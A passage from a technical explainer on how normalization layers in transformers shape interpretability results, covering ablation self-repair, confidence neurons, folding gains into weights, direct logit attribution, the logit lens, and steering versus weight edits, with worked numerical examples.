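| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.028 | 4% | 4% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 0.065 | 7% | 16% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.009 | 1% | 3% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.049 | 6% | 18% |

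In the three smaller models, self-repair more than made up for the loss, so the score rose slightly. Nearly all of the self-repair came from other components. The normalization scale restored between 1% and 15% of the removed contribution, well below 30%, although zero ablation usually changes the scale more than other ablations do.

The two results don't conflict, because the scale's contribution is proportional to the score it multiplies. Gupta and colleagues' score was only 4 to 5 logits in the intact models, so a 2% change in scale would restore about 0.1. The same change would restore 0.3 if the score were a logit of 15. How much normalization matters depends partly on whether a study reports one token's logit or the difference between two.

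In GPT-2 XL, zeroing ten retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of self-repair. Other heads and MLPs provided 0.51 logits of this, and *copy-suppression heads* provided another 0.32. These heads lower the logit of a token the model is about to predict, and lower it less when the signal for that token weakens. This leaves about 0.14 logits for the normalization scale. The scale's contribution never exceeded 0.21 logits, and it turned slightly negative when more than about 140 heads were missing. Since the score itself stayed positive on average, this would happen if the ablated stream had become longer than the original.

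Freezing the scale gives a more direct test. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of prompt in GPT-2 small, where three heads normally supply the name and eight documented backup heads take over if those three are missing. Removing the three lowered the score only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then measured how much more damage removing each remaining head did once the three were gone. When they held every normalization scale at its value from the intact run, the backups kept about 80% of this increase, while the average increase for the other heads fell below zero.

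The backups' response is therefore mostly real, but a changed scale can also make unrelated heads look like backups. The experiment also froze the input norms of later sublayers. When the residual stream gets shorter, normalization enlarges the remaining components that a pre-norm sublayer reads, which can change its output. Rushing and Nanda's method attributes such changes to the later sublayers, even though normalization caused them.

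Replacing an activation may change the scale less than deleting it, or change it in the opposite direction. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked models whether statements were true, then gave one or two important neurons the activations they would have had on a matching statement with the opposite answer. This changed the final scale by less than 3% in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In Gemma 2, the scale fell by about 7% on false statements and hardly changed on true ones. For the one later neuron they examined in detail in each model, the change in scale could explain at most 4.5% of the response, and in half the cases it would have pushed the response the wrong way. When they exaggerated the swap in Qwen, the residual stream grew on true statements, and the final norm reduced every remaining contribution by 11%. Ahmad and colleagues don't extend these findings to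 deletion, for which they still recommend freezing the scale.

### Removing a head before an output norm

Gemma 2 is the only model in these measurements that has output norms, and Ahmad and colleagues tracked only its final norm. An output norm adds a second place where the same arithmetic applies. The results below follow from the formula, but none of these studies measured them.

The decomposition of Gemma 2 in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* showed that all the heads in a sublayer share one normalization divisor. Suppose a sublayer has two heads whose outputs are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 4. Their sum has length 5, so if the norm rescales it to length 1, the heads contribute 0.6 and 0.8. Removing the first head raises the second head's contribution from 0.8 to 1.

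If the heads partly oppose each other, removing one can weaken the other instead:

| Cosine between the two heads | Second head's contribution before removal | After removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 1 | +52% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 | +25% |
| −0.375 | 1.00 | 1 | None |
| −0.75 | 1.51 | 1 | −34% |

These changes are much larger than the 2% in the earlier example because one head can make up most of a sublayer's output but only a small part of the final stream. The effect is greatest when the removed head produced most of the output. If two heads' outputs have lengths of 10 and 1, removing the longer one causes normalization to enlarge the shorter one tenfold, so a head that had little effect before can determine the direction of the whole update.

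Whether this rescaling offsets the loss depends on the sign of the other heads' combined contribution to the correct logit. Suppose the missing head contributed 0.5 and its removal enlarges the others by 25%. If the others together contributed 0.8, they now contribute 1.0, and the logit falls by 0.3. If they contributed −0.4, they now contribute −0.5, and the logit falls by 0.6. An output norm can therefore make the logit fall by more than the head's direct effect.

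The final norm may then have little left to compensate for. An output norm with a gain of 1 gives the update the same length with or without the head. If the update is also at right angles to the stream in both cases, the stream's length and the final norm's scale don't change. Removing a head from a pre-norm model slightly rescales everything in the stream, whereas with an output norm it can strongly rescale the other heads in the same sublayer without affecting the rest of the stream.

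The result of an output norm doesn't depend on the length of its input, so scaling every head to 1% of its strength barely changes the sublayer's update, although scaling them all to zero removes it completely. To weaken a sublayer gradually, a researcher has to scale its output after the norm.

The same arithmetic applies to the neurons of an MLP. Ahmad and colleagues say that only the final norm can rescale a neuron's fixed output direction before it reaches the logits. This is true of Llama and Qwen, but Gemma 2 also rescales it with a norm on the MLP's output, which their 4.5% limit doesn't cover.

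In a post-norm model, the rescaling affects the skip path. If a sublayer's output is as long as the stream and at right angles to it, normalizing their sum multiplies the old stream by 0.71. Removing the sublayer's output leaves the old stream at full length, 41% larger than it would have been. Later updates still dilute it, but if they are the same as in the intact run, the old stream stays 41% larger than in that run through to the output.

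Later sublayers react to earlier ones under several norm placements. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers correct the previous layer's output in pre-norm models and OLMo 2, and more strongly in Gemma 2. The paper suggests that because RMSNorm removes the stream's length from a sublayer's input, the sublayer may add too little when the stream is long. This can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 2 shows the same behaviour with no norm between the stream and its sublayers' inputs.

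### Neurons that work through the final scale

Some neurons, known as entropy neurons or confidence neurons, affect the output mainly by changing the normalization scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the first name, which refers to entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

A confidence neuron in the last MLP writes a long vector in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so it has little direct effect on any logit. But the vector lengthens the residual stream, so the final norm divides the stream by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and the neuron adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to a stream of length 4. The stream's length rises to 5, and the logits shrink to 3.2, 1.6 and 0. The first token's probability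 falls from 87% to 80%, but it still ranks first.

In GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. They set the activations of six confidence neurons and 100 random neurons to their averages, one neuron at a time, and measured the change in loss with and without freezing the final normalization scale. Freezing the scale made a large difference for the confidence neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect, but no significant difference for the random neurons. They found similar neurons in other pre-norm models, including Pythia and Llama 2 7B.

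One of the strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents a much larger loss when it is confidently wrong. It is also active on repeated text, where the next token is easy to guess. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated a 100-token passage and limited the neuron to its average activation from the first copy, entropy fell by up to 70% on the second copy.

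Attention heads influence this neuron. Induction heads, for example, recognize a repeated sequence and predict its continuation. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled one by making it attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation dropped substantially. Removing a head can therefore change the final scale in two ways, by taking the head's own output out of the stream and by changing what a confidence neuron writes later. The second effect is a learned response, although it works through the same division.

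This mechanism would have to work differently with an output norm, because a neuron can't lengthen the stream by writing a longer vector if the gain is 1 and the update stays at right angles to the stream. The neuron can only take up more of the update's fixed length, which reduces the contributions of other neurons in the same MLP. A larger gain on the directions that don't contribute to the unembedding's output could restore the usual effect. Removing normalization, as *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) does in GPT-2 models, leaves no scale for these neurons to change.

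### Is this really compensation?

"Rescaling" is a better name for this effect than "compensation", which wrongly suggests that the model detects a loss and makes up for it. A smaller divisor enlarges contributions that favour the wrong tokens as well as those that favour the right one, and it can't bring back information that only the missing component supplied. If the correct token's logit was already below average, the smaller divisor pushes it down further. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves deliberately, but came to see this part of self-repair as a side effect of how ablation changes the residual stream's length.

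Some reactions of later sublayers are passive in a similar way. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair works this way in general. In their experiments, the responses of 68 of the 81 later components they tested varied roughly in proportion to the strength of the original signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. This is good evidence that those 68 components don't respond only after damage, but most of it comes from a single true-or-false task.

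### Choosing an ablation

Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalization scale or avoiding zero ablation. Resample ablation usually changes the scale less, but not always. For one head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, zero, mean and resample ablation all had similar effects on the scale. Recording the length of the residual stream before and after the ablation is easy and shows whether the choice matters for a particular head.

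Other heads still react when an ablation replaces a head's output with something other than zeros. Gong and colleagues' method found the backup heads in GPT-2 small about equally well with zero, mean, resampled and random replacements. With each replacement, it ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head at least 94% of the time.

Freezing the scale removes the rescaling completely, but it also removes most of the effect of confidence neurons. Comparing a normal run with a frozen one can measure the difference. In an output-norm or sandwich model, the output norm's scale has to be frozen along with the final scale, because removing a head otherwise changes the divisor for the other heads in its sublayer.

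## Which parts of normalization can be folded into the weights, and what is done about the rest?

Freezing the scale deals only with the division in a normalization layer. In a pre-norm model, a researcher can fold the other steps (subtracting the mean, multiplying by the gain and adding the bias) into the neighbouring weight matrices without changing the model's predictions. Folding makes the model easier to analyse, but it also changes some internal activations, so an edit designed for the original model can have a different effect on the folded one.

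### Folding a LayerNorm step by step

Write $\hat x=(x-\mu)/\sigma$ for the vector after the subtraction and the division. The sublayer receives $\gamma\odot\hat x+\beta$, multiplies it by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$:

$$W(\gamma\odot\hat x+\beta)+b=W'\hat x+b',\qquad W'=W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma),\qquad b'=W\beta+b .$$

The new matrix $W'$ is $W$ with each column multiplied by the matching gain, and the new bias $b'$ is the original bias plus $W\beta$. The normalization layer then needs no gain or bias.

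For example, the stream (5, 1) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so $\hat x$ is (1, −1). Take a gain of (2, 0.5), no biases and

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the original model, the gain turns (1, −1) into (2, −0.5), which $W$ maps to (1, 4). In the folded model, $W'$ maps (1, −1) directly to (1, 4).

The gain has to be folded into every matrix that reads the normalization layer's output. In attention, these are the query, key and value matrices. In an MLP, they are the input matrices, plus the router if the layer is a mixture of experts. The gain of the final norm goes into the unembedding. GPT-2 and Gemma use one matrix as both embedding and unembedding, so folding requires a separate copy for the unembedding; otherwise the final gain would also rescale the model's input.

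Mean subtraction can be folded into the matrices that write to the stream. Subtracting the mean multiplies a vector by the projection $M=I-\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top/d$. Since the stream is a sum, projecting each term gives the same result as projecting the total. If the embedding is (1, 3) and an update is (4, 0), the stream is (5, 3), which LayerNorm centres to (1, −1). Centring the two vectors first gives (−1, 1) and (2, −2), which also sum to (1, −1).

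Multiplying every embedding, output matrix and output bias by $M$ therefore keeps the residual stream's mean at zero throughout the model. Subtracting the mean then has no effect, and the standard deviation equals the root mean square, so the layer is now an RMSNorm with a gain of 1.

Centring the weights works in a pre-norm LayerNorm model because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the residual stream before any other component uses it. Sublayers in a model trained with RMSNorm can use the mean, so centring the weights would change the model's predictions, and only the gain can be folded in.

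### Rotating the stream

Ashkboos and colleagues use the same steps to convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm before compressing them.

 Their method, *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), relies on a symmetry of RMSNorm without a gain. A rotation $Q$ changes a vector's direction but not its length, so

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qx)=Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x).$$

Multiplying every matrix that writes to the residual stream by the rotation $Q$, and undoing that rotation in every matrix that reads from it, therefore leaves the model's function unchanged. The gain must be folded into the weights first, because scaling individual coordinates and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then scaling.

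SliceGPT applies rotations that put most of the residual stream's variation into some of the coordinates, then deletes the others. It removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B and OPT 66B while preserving 99% of their zero-shot performance. Phi-2, a much smaller model, kept 90%.

Adding $Qv$ to the rotated model has the same effect as adding the steering vector $v$ to the original. An edit to one coordinate in the original model generally becomes an edit to many in the rotated one. SliceGPT also computes a separate rotation for each block, so the skip path has to convert between rotations, and a vector taken from one block needs the same conversion before use at another.

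### Folding in practice

TransformerLens, an open-source library for recording and editing activations, has an older loader that folds and centres the weights by default. Version 3 introduced a new loader that keeps the raw weights unless the user turns on a "compatibility mode". The older loader still works, so two researchers using the same version of the library can have different weights for the same model.

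For RMSNorm models, the documentation of TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* says to disable bias folding and centring. The library can also centre the unembedding, which subtracts the average logit from every logit. This normally leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it would change them in Gemma 2, which applies a nonlinear cap to the logits afterwards.

Another option moves the value biases of all the heads into one output bias for the attention sublayer. This doesn't affect the model's output, because attention weights sum to one and a value bias therefore adds the same vector whatever the head attends to. But it does change zero ablation. Zeroing a head in a raw GPT-2 also removes the constant that comes from its value bias and LayerNorm's bias, while in the processed model that constant is part of the sublayer's output bias and remains. Mean ablation gives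 the same result in both models, because replacing a head's output with its average keeps the constant in either case.

Rounding can cause further differences. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that in mixture-of-experts models, a tiny numerical error can send a token to a different expert, so it suggests skipping the weight processing for these models.

### Where folding fails

A normalization layer's gain can be folded into the next weight matrices only if nothing else receives the layer's output. Under post-norm, the skip path also receives it. For example, if an RMSNorm produces (1, −1) before its gain of (2, 0.5), the stream becomes (2, −0.5). If the next sublayer adds (1, 1), the sum is (3, 0.5). After folding, the sublayer would still add (1, 1), but the skip path would carry (1, −1), so the sum would be (2, 0). Correcting this would require multiplying the skip path by the gain,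 so folding would not eliminate the multiplication.

A post-norm LayerNorm must also still subtract the mean, because its gain and bias give the stream a new mean that the next sublayer receives. The last normalization is an exception and can be folded into the unembedding if nothing else uses its output. SliceGPT's pseudocode places the norm after the addition, as in a post-norm model. If the pseudocode were taken literally, its treatment of the gains would be wrong, but the conversion is valid for pre-norm models such as Llama 2.

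An output norm poses a different problem. Its result joins a sum that all later sublayers read, so no later matrix can absorb the gain for this sublayer alone. The sublayer's own output matrix comes before the division, and putting the gain there changes the divisor. The table shows this for an RMSNorm with a gain of (2, 0.5):

| Sublayer's raw output | Correct update | Update with the gain moved before the division | Correction needed |
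|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (1.70, 0.57) | (1.34, 0.45) | × 1.26 |
| (4, 3) | (2.26, 0.42) | (1.39, 0.26) | × 1.63 |

Folding an output norm's gain into the weights before it gives a vector with the right direction but the wrong length. The error is a factor that depends on the output, so no constant can correct it. In a sandwich model, the gains of the input norms and the final norm can be folded into the weights, but those of the output norms can't. In OLMo 2, only the final norm's gain can be folded.

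*Add Olmo2 architecture adapter tests*, RecreationalMath's proposed addition to TransformerLens, explains that the library disables folding for OLMo 2 because folding "would corrupt the weights". The tests also cover a case where activation names could mislead researchers. In Llama, the input to a layer's second norm is the residual stream between attention and the MLP. In OLMo 2, the second norm follows the MLP, so its input is the MLP's raw output. The library therefore needs a special rule for OLMo 2, so that researchers who ask for the stream in the middle of the layer don't edit the MLP's output instead.

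### Replacing output norms with fixed scales

*Pangu Light* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) folds output norms into the weights approximately. The team ran sample text through its sandwich models and averaged the inverse of each output norm's scale over all tokens. Multiplying the norm's gain by this average gives a fixed multiplier for each coordinate, which can be folded into the sublayer's output matrix. Removing the output norms this way made a 38-billion-parameter model up to 6% faster on Huawei's Ascend chips.

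The replacement would be exact only if a sublayer's raw output had the same length for every token. If the scale is 1 for one token and 4 for another, using the average inverse, 0.625, makes the first token's update 0.625 times its correct length and the second's 2.5 times. The accuracy of the approximation therefore depends on how much the scale differs between tokens. The team argues that the variance of these outputs settles down late in training, but a value that is stable from one training step to the next can still differ greatly between tokens.

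The team measured the cost on a 14-billion-parameter model:

| Output norms | Average of six benchmarks | MMLU (exam questions) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 59.9 | 73.7 | 38.1 |
| Replaced with fixed scales | 59.0 | 72.9 | 38.1 |
| Deleted | 51.2 | 64.6 | 29.0 |

The replacement lowered the score by 0.9 points, which is small, especially next to the 8.7 points lost by deletion. The team tested the models after fine-tuning on about 9 billion tokens, during which the other weights could adapt, so the scores don't show how much the replacement alone reduces performance.

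Fixed scales also change how a model responds to edits. With a fixed scale, removing one head no longer rescales the others in its sublayer, and tripling the sublayer's output triples the update. Ablating the converted model could therefore give different results from ablating the original, even if both models had the same benchmark scores.

### Moving a vector between raw and folded models

Folding a pre-norm model's gain into the weights does not change the residual stream, because the gain acts only on the copy that a sublayer reads. A steering vector for Llama's residual stream therefore works equally well with raw and folded weights.

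After the input norm, the activation is $\gamma\odot\hat x+\beta$ in the raw model and $\hat x$ in the folded model. In the two-dimensional example, adding (1, 1) at this site changes the result of the matrix multiplication by (3, 7) in the raw model and by (3, 8) in the folded model. To reproduce the raw model's edit in the folded model, the researcher has to divide the vector by the gain, which gives (0.5, 2).

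Converting a LayerNorm model to RMSNorm can change the effect of an edit to its residual stream. Adding (5, 5) to the stream (1, −1) leaves LayerNorm's output at (1, −1), because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. After conversion, the same edit gives about (1.18, 0.78), so the second coordinate changes sign. Subtracting the steering vector's own mean before adding it prevents this. Centring the stream can also shorten it, so a coefficient defined as a fraction of the stream's length may need adjusting.

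### The final gain in the unembedding

Researchers often multiply a vector by the unembedding to see which tokens it makes more likely. This calculation includes the final normalization layer's gain only if the gain has been folded into the unembedding, so the same code gives different results with raw and folded weights.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* shows how much the final norm's gain can change a vector's top tokens in a model with gains as large as Gemma 2's. The study used raw weights and compared the top tokens with and without the final norm. Without it, the top tokens for the "afraid" vector were forms of "panic" and "paranoia". With it, the list began with unrelated word fragments, and "guilt" dropped out of the top five for "guilty". The "angry" list stayed clean, and the "calm" list arguably improved. Folded weights would give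 the same rankings as applying the final norm, because dividing a vector by a positive number doesn't reorder the tokens.

The paper concludes that the plain projection is the right tool for these vectors. Each one is a difference between averages, so it lacks the rest of a real activation, which according to the paper limits the effect of the large gains. That is reasonable for finding which token vectors an emotion vector resembles, but less convincing for predicting what adding the vector would do, because the Jacobian of the final norm applies the gain to any small edit, whatever else is in the stream. The messier lists that include the gain are harder to read, but they are probably closer to the vector's direct effect.

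The study used the normalized version to find where in the network emotion words become readable. Out of 256,000 tokens, the median rank of an emotion's own word improved from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends folded weights for such analyses and warns that raw weights give wrong attributions. Raw weights give equally accurate attributions if the researcher explicitly applies the final normalization gain, which in Gemma 2 is one plus the stored weight.

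### Freezing the division

Folding can't remove the division by the normalization scale $\rho$, but with a frozen scale the division becomes multiplication by a fixed number.

*Direct logit attribution* uses this to split a logit into contributions from individual components. If the final stream of an RMSNorm model is the sum of the vectors $c_1,\ldots,c_n$, the contribution of $c_k$ to the logit of token $t$ is

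$$\frac{u_t\cdot(\gamma\odot c_k)}{\rho},$$

where $u_t$ is the unembedding's vector for that token. The contributions add up exactly to the logit. Splitting a sublayer's update into single heads also requires the frozen scale of the output norm, if there is one.

In a post-norm model, a contribution passes through every later normalization on its way to the output. With RMSNorm, the output of sublayer $k$ arrives multiplied, coordinate by coordinate, by

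$$\prod_{j=k}^{L}\frac{\gamma_j}{\rho_j},$$

where $L$ is the number of sublayers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the corresponding formula for LayerNorm, which has extra terms for the means and biases. An attribution that used only the last scale would be wrong for every sublayer but the last.

*Attribution patching* is a fast approximation to activation patching, which needs a separate run for each activation it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation. If an activation is $a$ in the original run and $a'$ in the other, and $m$ is the output of interest, the estimate is

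$$(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

An ordinary gradient accounts for changes in the normalization scale to first order. To freeze the scale, the researcher has to make the software treat it as a constant when computing the gradient.

The choice can make a large difference. Suppose the final stream is the sum of two components, (3, 0) and (0, 4), the gain is 1, and the logit equals the first coordinate after normalization. The scale is then 3.54, so the logit is 3/3.54, or 0.85.

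| Component removed | Actual change in the logit | Estimate with a frozen scale | Estimate from the full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.54 |
| (0, 4) | +0.57 | 0 | +0.54 |

With the scale frozen, the estimated effect of removing (0, 4) is zero, because removing it raises the logit only by reducing the norm of the residual stream. The full gradient includes that effect but underestimates the effect of removing (3, 0).

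The two gradient estimates cancel because RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on the length of its input. Scaling all the components together leaves the logit unchanged, so their gradient contributions must sum to zero. Frozen-scale contributions sum to the logit, so they are better for measuring how much each component contributed to it, while the full gradient is better for predicting the effect of a small edit.

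Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, freeze normalization throughout the network. An attribution graph traces how a model arrived at its output on one prompt. The method replaces the MLPs with modules built from more interpretable units, called features, and adds error terms so the new model matches the original on that prompt. It then holds the attention patterns and normalization scales at their values from the original run. As a result, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of earlier features and other fixed terms, and each arrow in the graph stands for one term of that sum.

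Because the scales are held fixed, the graph can't show what determined them or how an edit would change them. Confidence neurons, which act mainly through the final scale, would appear to have almost no effect on the output. Testing a graph's explanation therefore requires intervening on the original model, with its scales free to change.

### The logit lens

The *logit lens* applies the final norm and the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. In a pre-norm model, this is equivalent to setting the output of every later sublayer to zero. The same is true of output-norm and sandwich models that use RMSNorm, because RMSNorm maps a zero vector to zero.

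The logit lens computes the final normalization scale from the intermediate stream, whereas direct logit attribution uses the scale computed from the final stream. With RMSNorm, the choice of scale affects the model's apparent confidence but not the ranking of tokens. If the intermediate stream has a fifth of the final stream's norm, using the final scale would make every logit a fifth as large and the probabilities much more even.

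In a post-norm model, the intermediate stream has not yet passed through the later normalizations, and their gains can multiply into a large change. A gain of 1.1 on one coordinate in each of 28 normalizations would enlarge it about 14-fold relative to a coordinate whose gain was always 1. Applying only the final norm would leave out nearly all of this change.

Sandmann and colleagues adapted the lens to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose network has 15 post-norm layers and treats each square of the board as a token. They set the outputs of all later attention and MLP sublayers to zero, along with the later normalization biases. They kept the later normalizations and their gains, and recomputed the mean and standard deviation at each one. Keeping the biases as well changed the share of chess puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

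The adapted lens produced meaningful moves. In a tournament between the layers, the Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,030 after the ninth and 2,268 for the full network. The lens also revealed "forgotten" puzzles, which an intermediate layer solved but the full network got wrong. Sandmann and colleagues attribute these failures to the late layers' preference for safe moves, and steering against that preference recovered 71.7% of the puzzles.

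Zeroing the later sublayers also removes the dilution they would cause, so the lens can make an early signal look stronger than it is in the full network. Leela's network limits this dilution by multiplying the skip path by about 2.34 before each addition. If every update were as long as the stream and at right angles to it, a signal present at the start would keep about 8% of its share after 30 sublayers, compared with 0.003% in an ordinary post-norm model. But dilution over many layers can't explain most of the forgotten puzzles, because 63.4% of them were still solved after the last attention sublayer, when only the final MLP and its normalization remained.

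## When does a change to the weights reproduce a change to the activations?

Folding changes a model's weights without changing its function. A researcher may instead want a weight change that alters the function exactly as an activation edit does. In a pre-norm model, this is possible for two common edits, adding a constant vector and removing a direction, because the result of a sublayer's output matrix is added to the residual stream without modification.

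### Adding a constant vector

The last step of a sublayer multiplies its internal activations $m$ by an output matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. If a researcher then adds a vector $v$ to the stream, the result is

$$(x+Wm+b)+v\;=\;x+Wm+(b+v).$$

Steering with $v$ after the sublayer is the same as changing the output bias from $b$ to $b+v$, but only if the researcher steers at every token, because a bias applies to every token.

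Many recent models, including Llama and Gemma, have no output bias, and changing the output matrix $W$ is a poor substitute. Adding $vm^\top/\|m\|^2$ to $W$ changes the output by exactly $v$ at a token whose internal activations are $m$. At a token with activations $m'$, it changes the output by $v$ multiplied by $m\cdot m'/\|m\|^2$, so the strength of the steering varies from token to token.

Zhu and Khalili (2026) point out in *WAQS* that an edit to a linear layer's output can be folded into that layer exactly when the edit is affine. An affine edit multiplies the output by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Rotating every output by the same matrix is affine, but rotating each activation to a target concept score, as Aparin and Gaintseva did, is not, because the angle depends on the activation.

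### Removing a direction

Let $u$ be a unit vector that represents grammatical tense, such as the scaled difference between average activations on past-tense and present-tense sentences. The matrix $P=I-uu^\top$ removes a vector's component along $u$. The activation edit applies $P$ to the residual stream after the embedding and after every sublayer. The weight edit multiplies every embedding and each sublayer's output matrix and output bias by $P$.

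To see that they agree, suppose that both edited models have the same stream $x$ before some sublayer and that $x$ has no component along $u$, so $Px=x$. Both sublayers read the same input, so they compute the same $m$. The activation edit then gives

$$P(x+Wm+b)=Px+PWm+Pb=x+(PW)m+Pb,$$

which is what the weight edit gives. The new stream is again the same in both models and has no component along $u$, so the argument repeats at the next sublayer. The edited embeddings provide the starting point.

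Leaving the embeddings unedited would break the equivalence between the change to the weights and the change to the activations. For example, if $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, a token embedding of (3, 1) has a component of 2.83 along $u$, and the skip path would carry that component to the final norm.

The gain of an input norm can give the sublayer's copy of the stream a component along $u$ even when the stream has none. This doesn't affect the proof, because the same thing happens in both models.

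### Why output norm breaks the equivalence

With an output norm, the weight edit still has the intended effect on the sublayer's raw output $y=Wm+b$. But the residual stream receives $\gamma\odot y/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the root mean square of $y$, so both the division and the gain alter the edit's effect on the stream.

Removing the tense component usually shortens $y$, so the norm scales up what remains, as it does when a head is removed. The division alone can't restore the tense component, because it only changes the vector's length.

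The gain can bring it back. Suppose the gain is (2, 1) and the edited raw output is (1, −1), which has no component along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Its root mean square is 1, so the division changes nothing, and the gain turns it into (2, −1). The component along the removed direction is now

$$\frac{2-1}{\sqrt2}=\frac1{\sqrt2}\approx0.71 .$$

The edit removes the direction from the weights, but the sublayer still writes it to the residual stream unless the normalization gain is equal on all coordinates where the direction is nonzero.

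A changed bias fails as well. The table shows what happens when a researcher adds (1, 1) to the output bias of a sublayer with the same gain:

| Raw output before the edit | Original update | Update after the edit | Change in what enters the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (2.83, 0) | (0.83, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (2, 0.41) |
| (10, −10) | (2, −1) | (2.19, −0.90) | (0.19, 0.10) |

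In a pre-norm model, the change would be (1, 1) in every row. Here it depends on the token, and it nearly disappears when the raw output has a large norm.

### Post-norm

Under post-norm, the gain acts on the whole stream. If the sum of the stream and the sublayer's output is (1, −1), the same gain again produces (2, −1), and the component along the direction that the edit should have removed is now 32% of the stream's length. If the next sublayer adds nothing and the next norm has the same gain, the stream becomes (2.53, −0.63) and the figure rises to 51%. Real gains differ between layers and may partly offset one another, but every norm can reintroduce the direction. LayerNorm's bias can also add the direction directly to the stream.

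An activation edit that removes the direction after every norm would keep the residual stream free of it, so the activation edit and the weight edit already differ after the first norm. Adding a constant vector is less of a problem, because changing the output bias still has the same effect as adding the vector just before the normalization, though not just after it.

### Copying the effect of a prompt

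In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) studied whether changing a block's MLP weights could give the same output without the earlier text in a prompt. Removing that text changes what attention adds to the residual stream at the current token, and the new weights must make up the difference. In a Llama-style block, changing the MLP's matrices is enough, because the output matrix can add whatever the skip path now lacks. They found a related limit in Gemma-style blocks, where their exact solution also changes the output norm's gain.

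Without a gain, an exact match is generally impossible because every update would have length $\sqrt d$. With two coordinates, that length is about 1.41, so no change to the matrices could produce an update of (2, 0), which has length 2.

A gain makes the match possible, but the calculation is sensitive to rounding error. To add a given amount to one coordinate, the gain must change by that amount divided by the coordinate's normalized value, which may be close to zero. In tests on Gemma 3 with 16-bit arithmetic, the altered model chose the same next token as the original 87.5% of the time. The match was perfect with 32-bit arithmetic or a more stable formula. Falcon, which has no output norm, matched perfectly even with 16-bit arithmetic. Each of these solutions holds for only one token at a time, so they aren't fixed weight edits.

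### Where steering can stand in for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes many weights at once. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked where steering could best imitate fine-tuning. They compared steering before the MLP, after the MLP, and after the whole block, once the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream.

For small changes, fine-tuning shifts the MLP's output by

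$$\Delta W\,m+W\,\Delta m ,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change to the output matrix and $\Delta m$ is the change in the internal activations that comes from retraining the input matrices. Steering before the MLP leaves the output matrix alone, so it can imitate only the $W\,\Delta m$ part. Even that match is generally approximate, because one shift of the input has to reproduce the effects of changes to two separate input matrices. Steering after the MLP can cover both parts.

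In a pre-norm model, adding a fixed vector after the MLP is the same as adding it after the block. The two sites differ when a trained module, called an adapter, computes the shift from the activation at its site. After the MLP, the adapter's input is only the MLP's output, but after the block it is the whole residual stream, including attention's output. Adila and colleagues support intervening after the block by showing that the MLP's output is only 40–70% as long as the block's output in a Llama 3.2 model. This is suggestive, but it measures the size of the activations, not how much of fine-tuning's effect passes through the MLP.

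Normalization has a small role in the analysis. An appendix includes the input norm's Jacobian as an optional factor for steering before that norm, which doesn't apply to edits after the MLP. The analysis leaves out output norms, although Gemma 3 1B, one of the models tested, has them. In that model, a vector added to the MLP's raw output would also pass through the output norm's Jacobian. A vector added after the block would not, which is another reason to prefer the later site in sandwich models.

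The experiments trained a small adapter after every block and compared it with full fine-tuning on six benchmarks. LoRA, a standard method that trains small additions to the weight matrices, had about ten times as many trainable parameters as the adapter. ReFT, an earlier steering method, had the same number as the adapter.

| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Adapter after every block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 |
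| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 |

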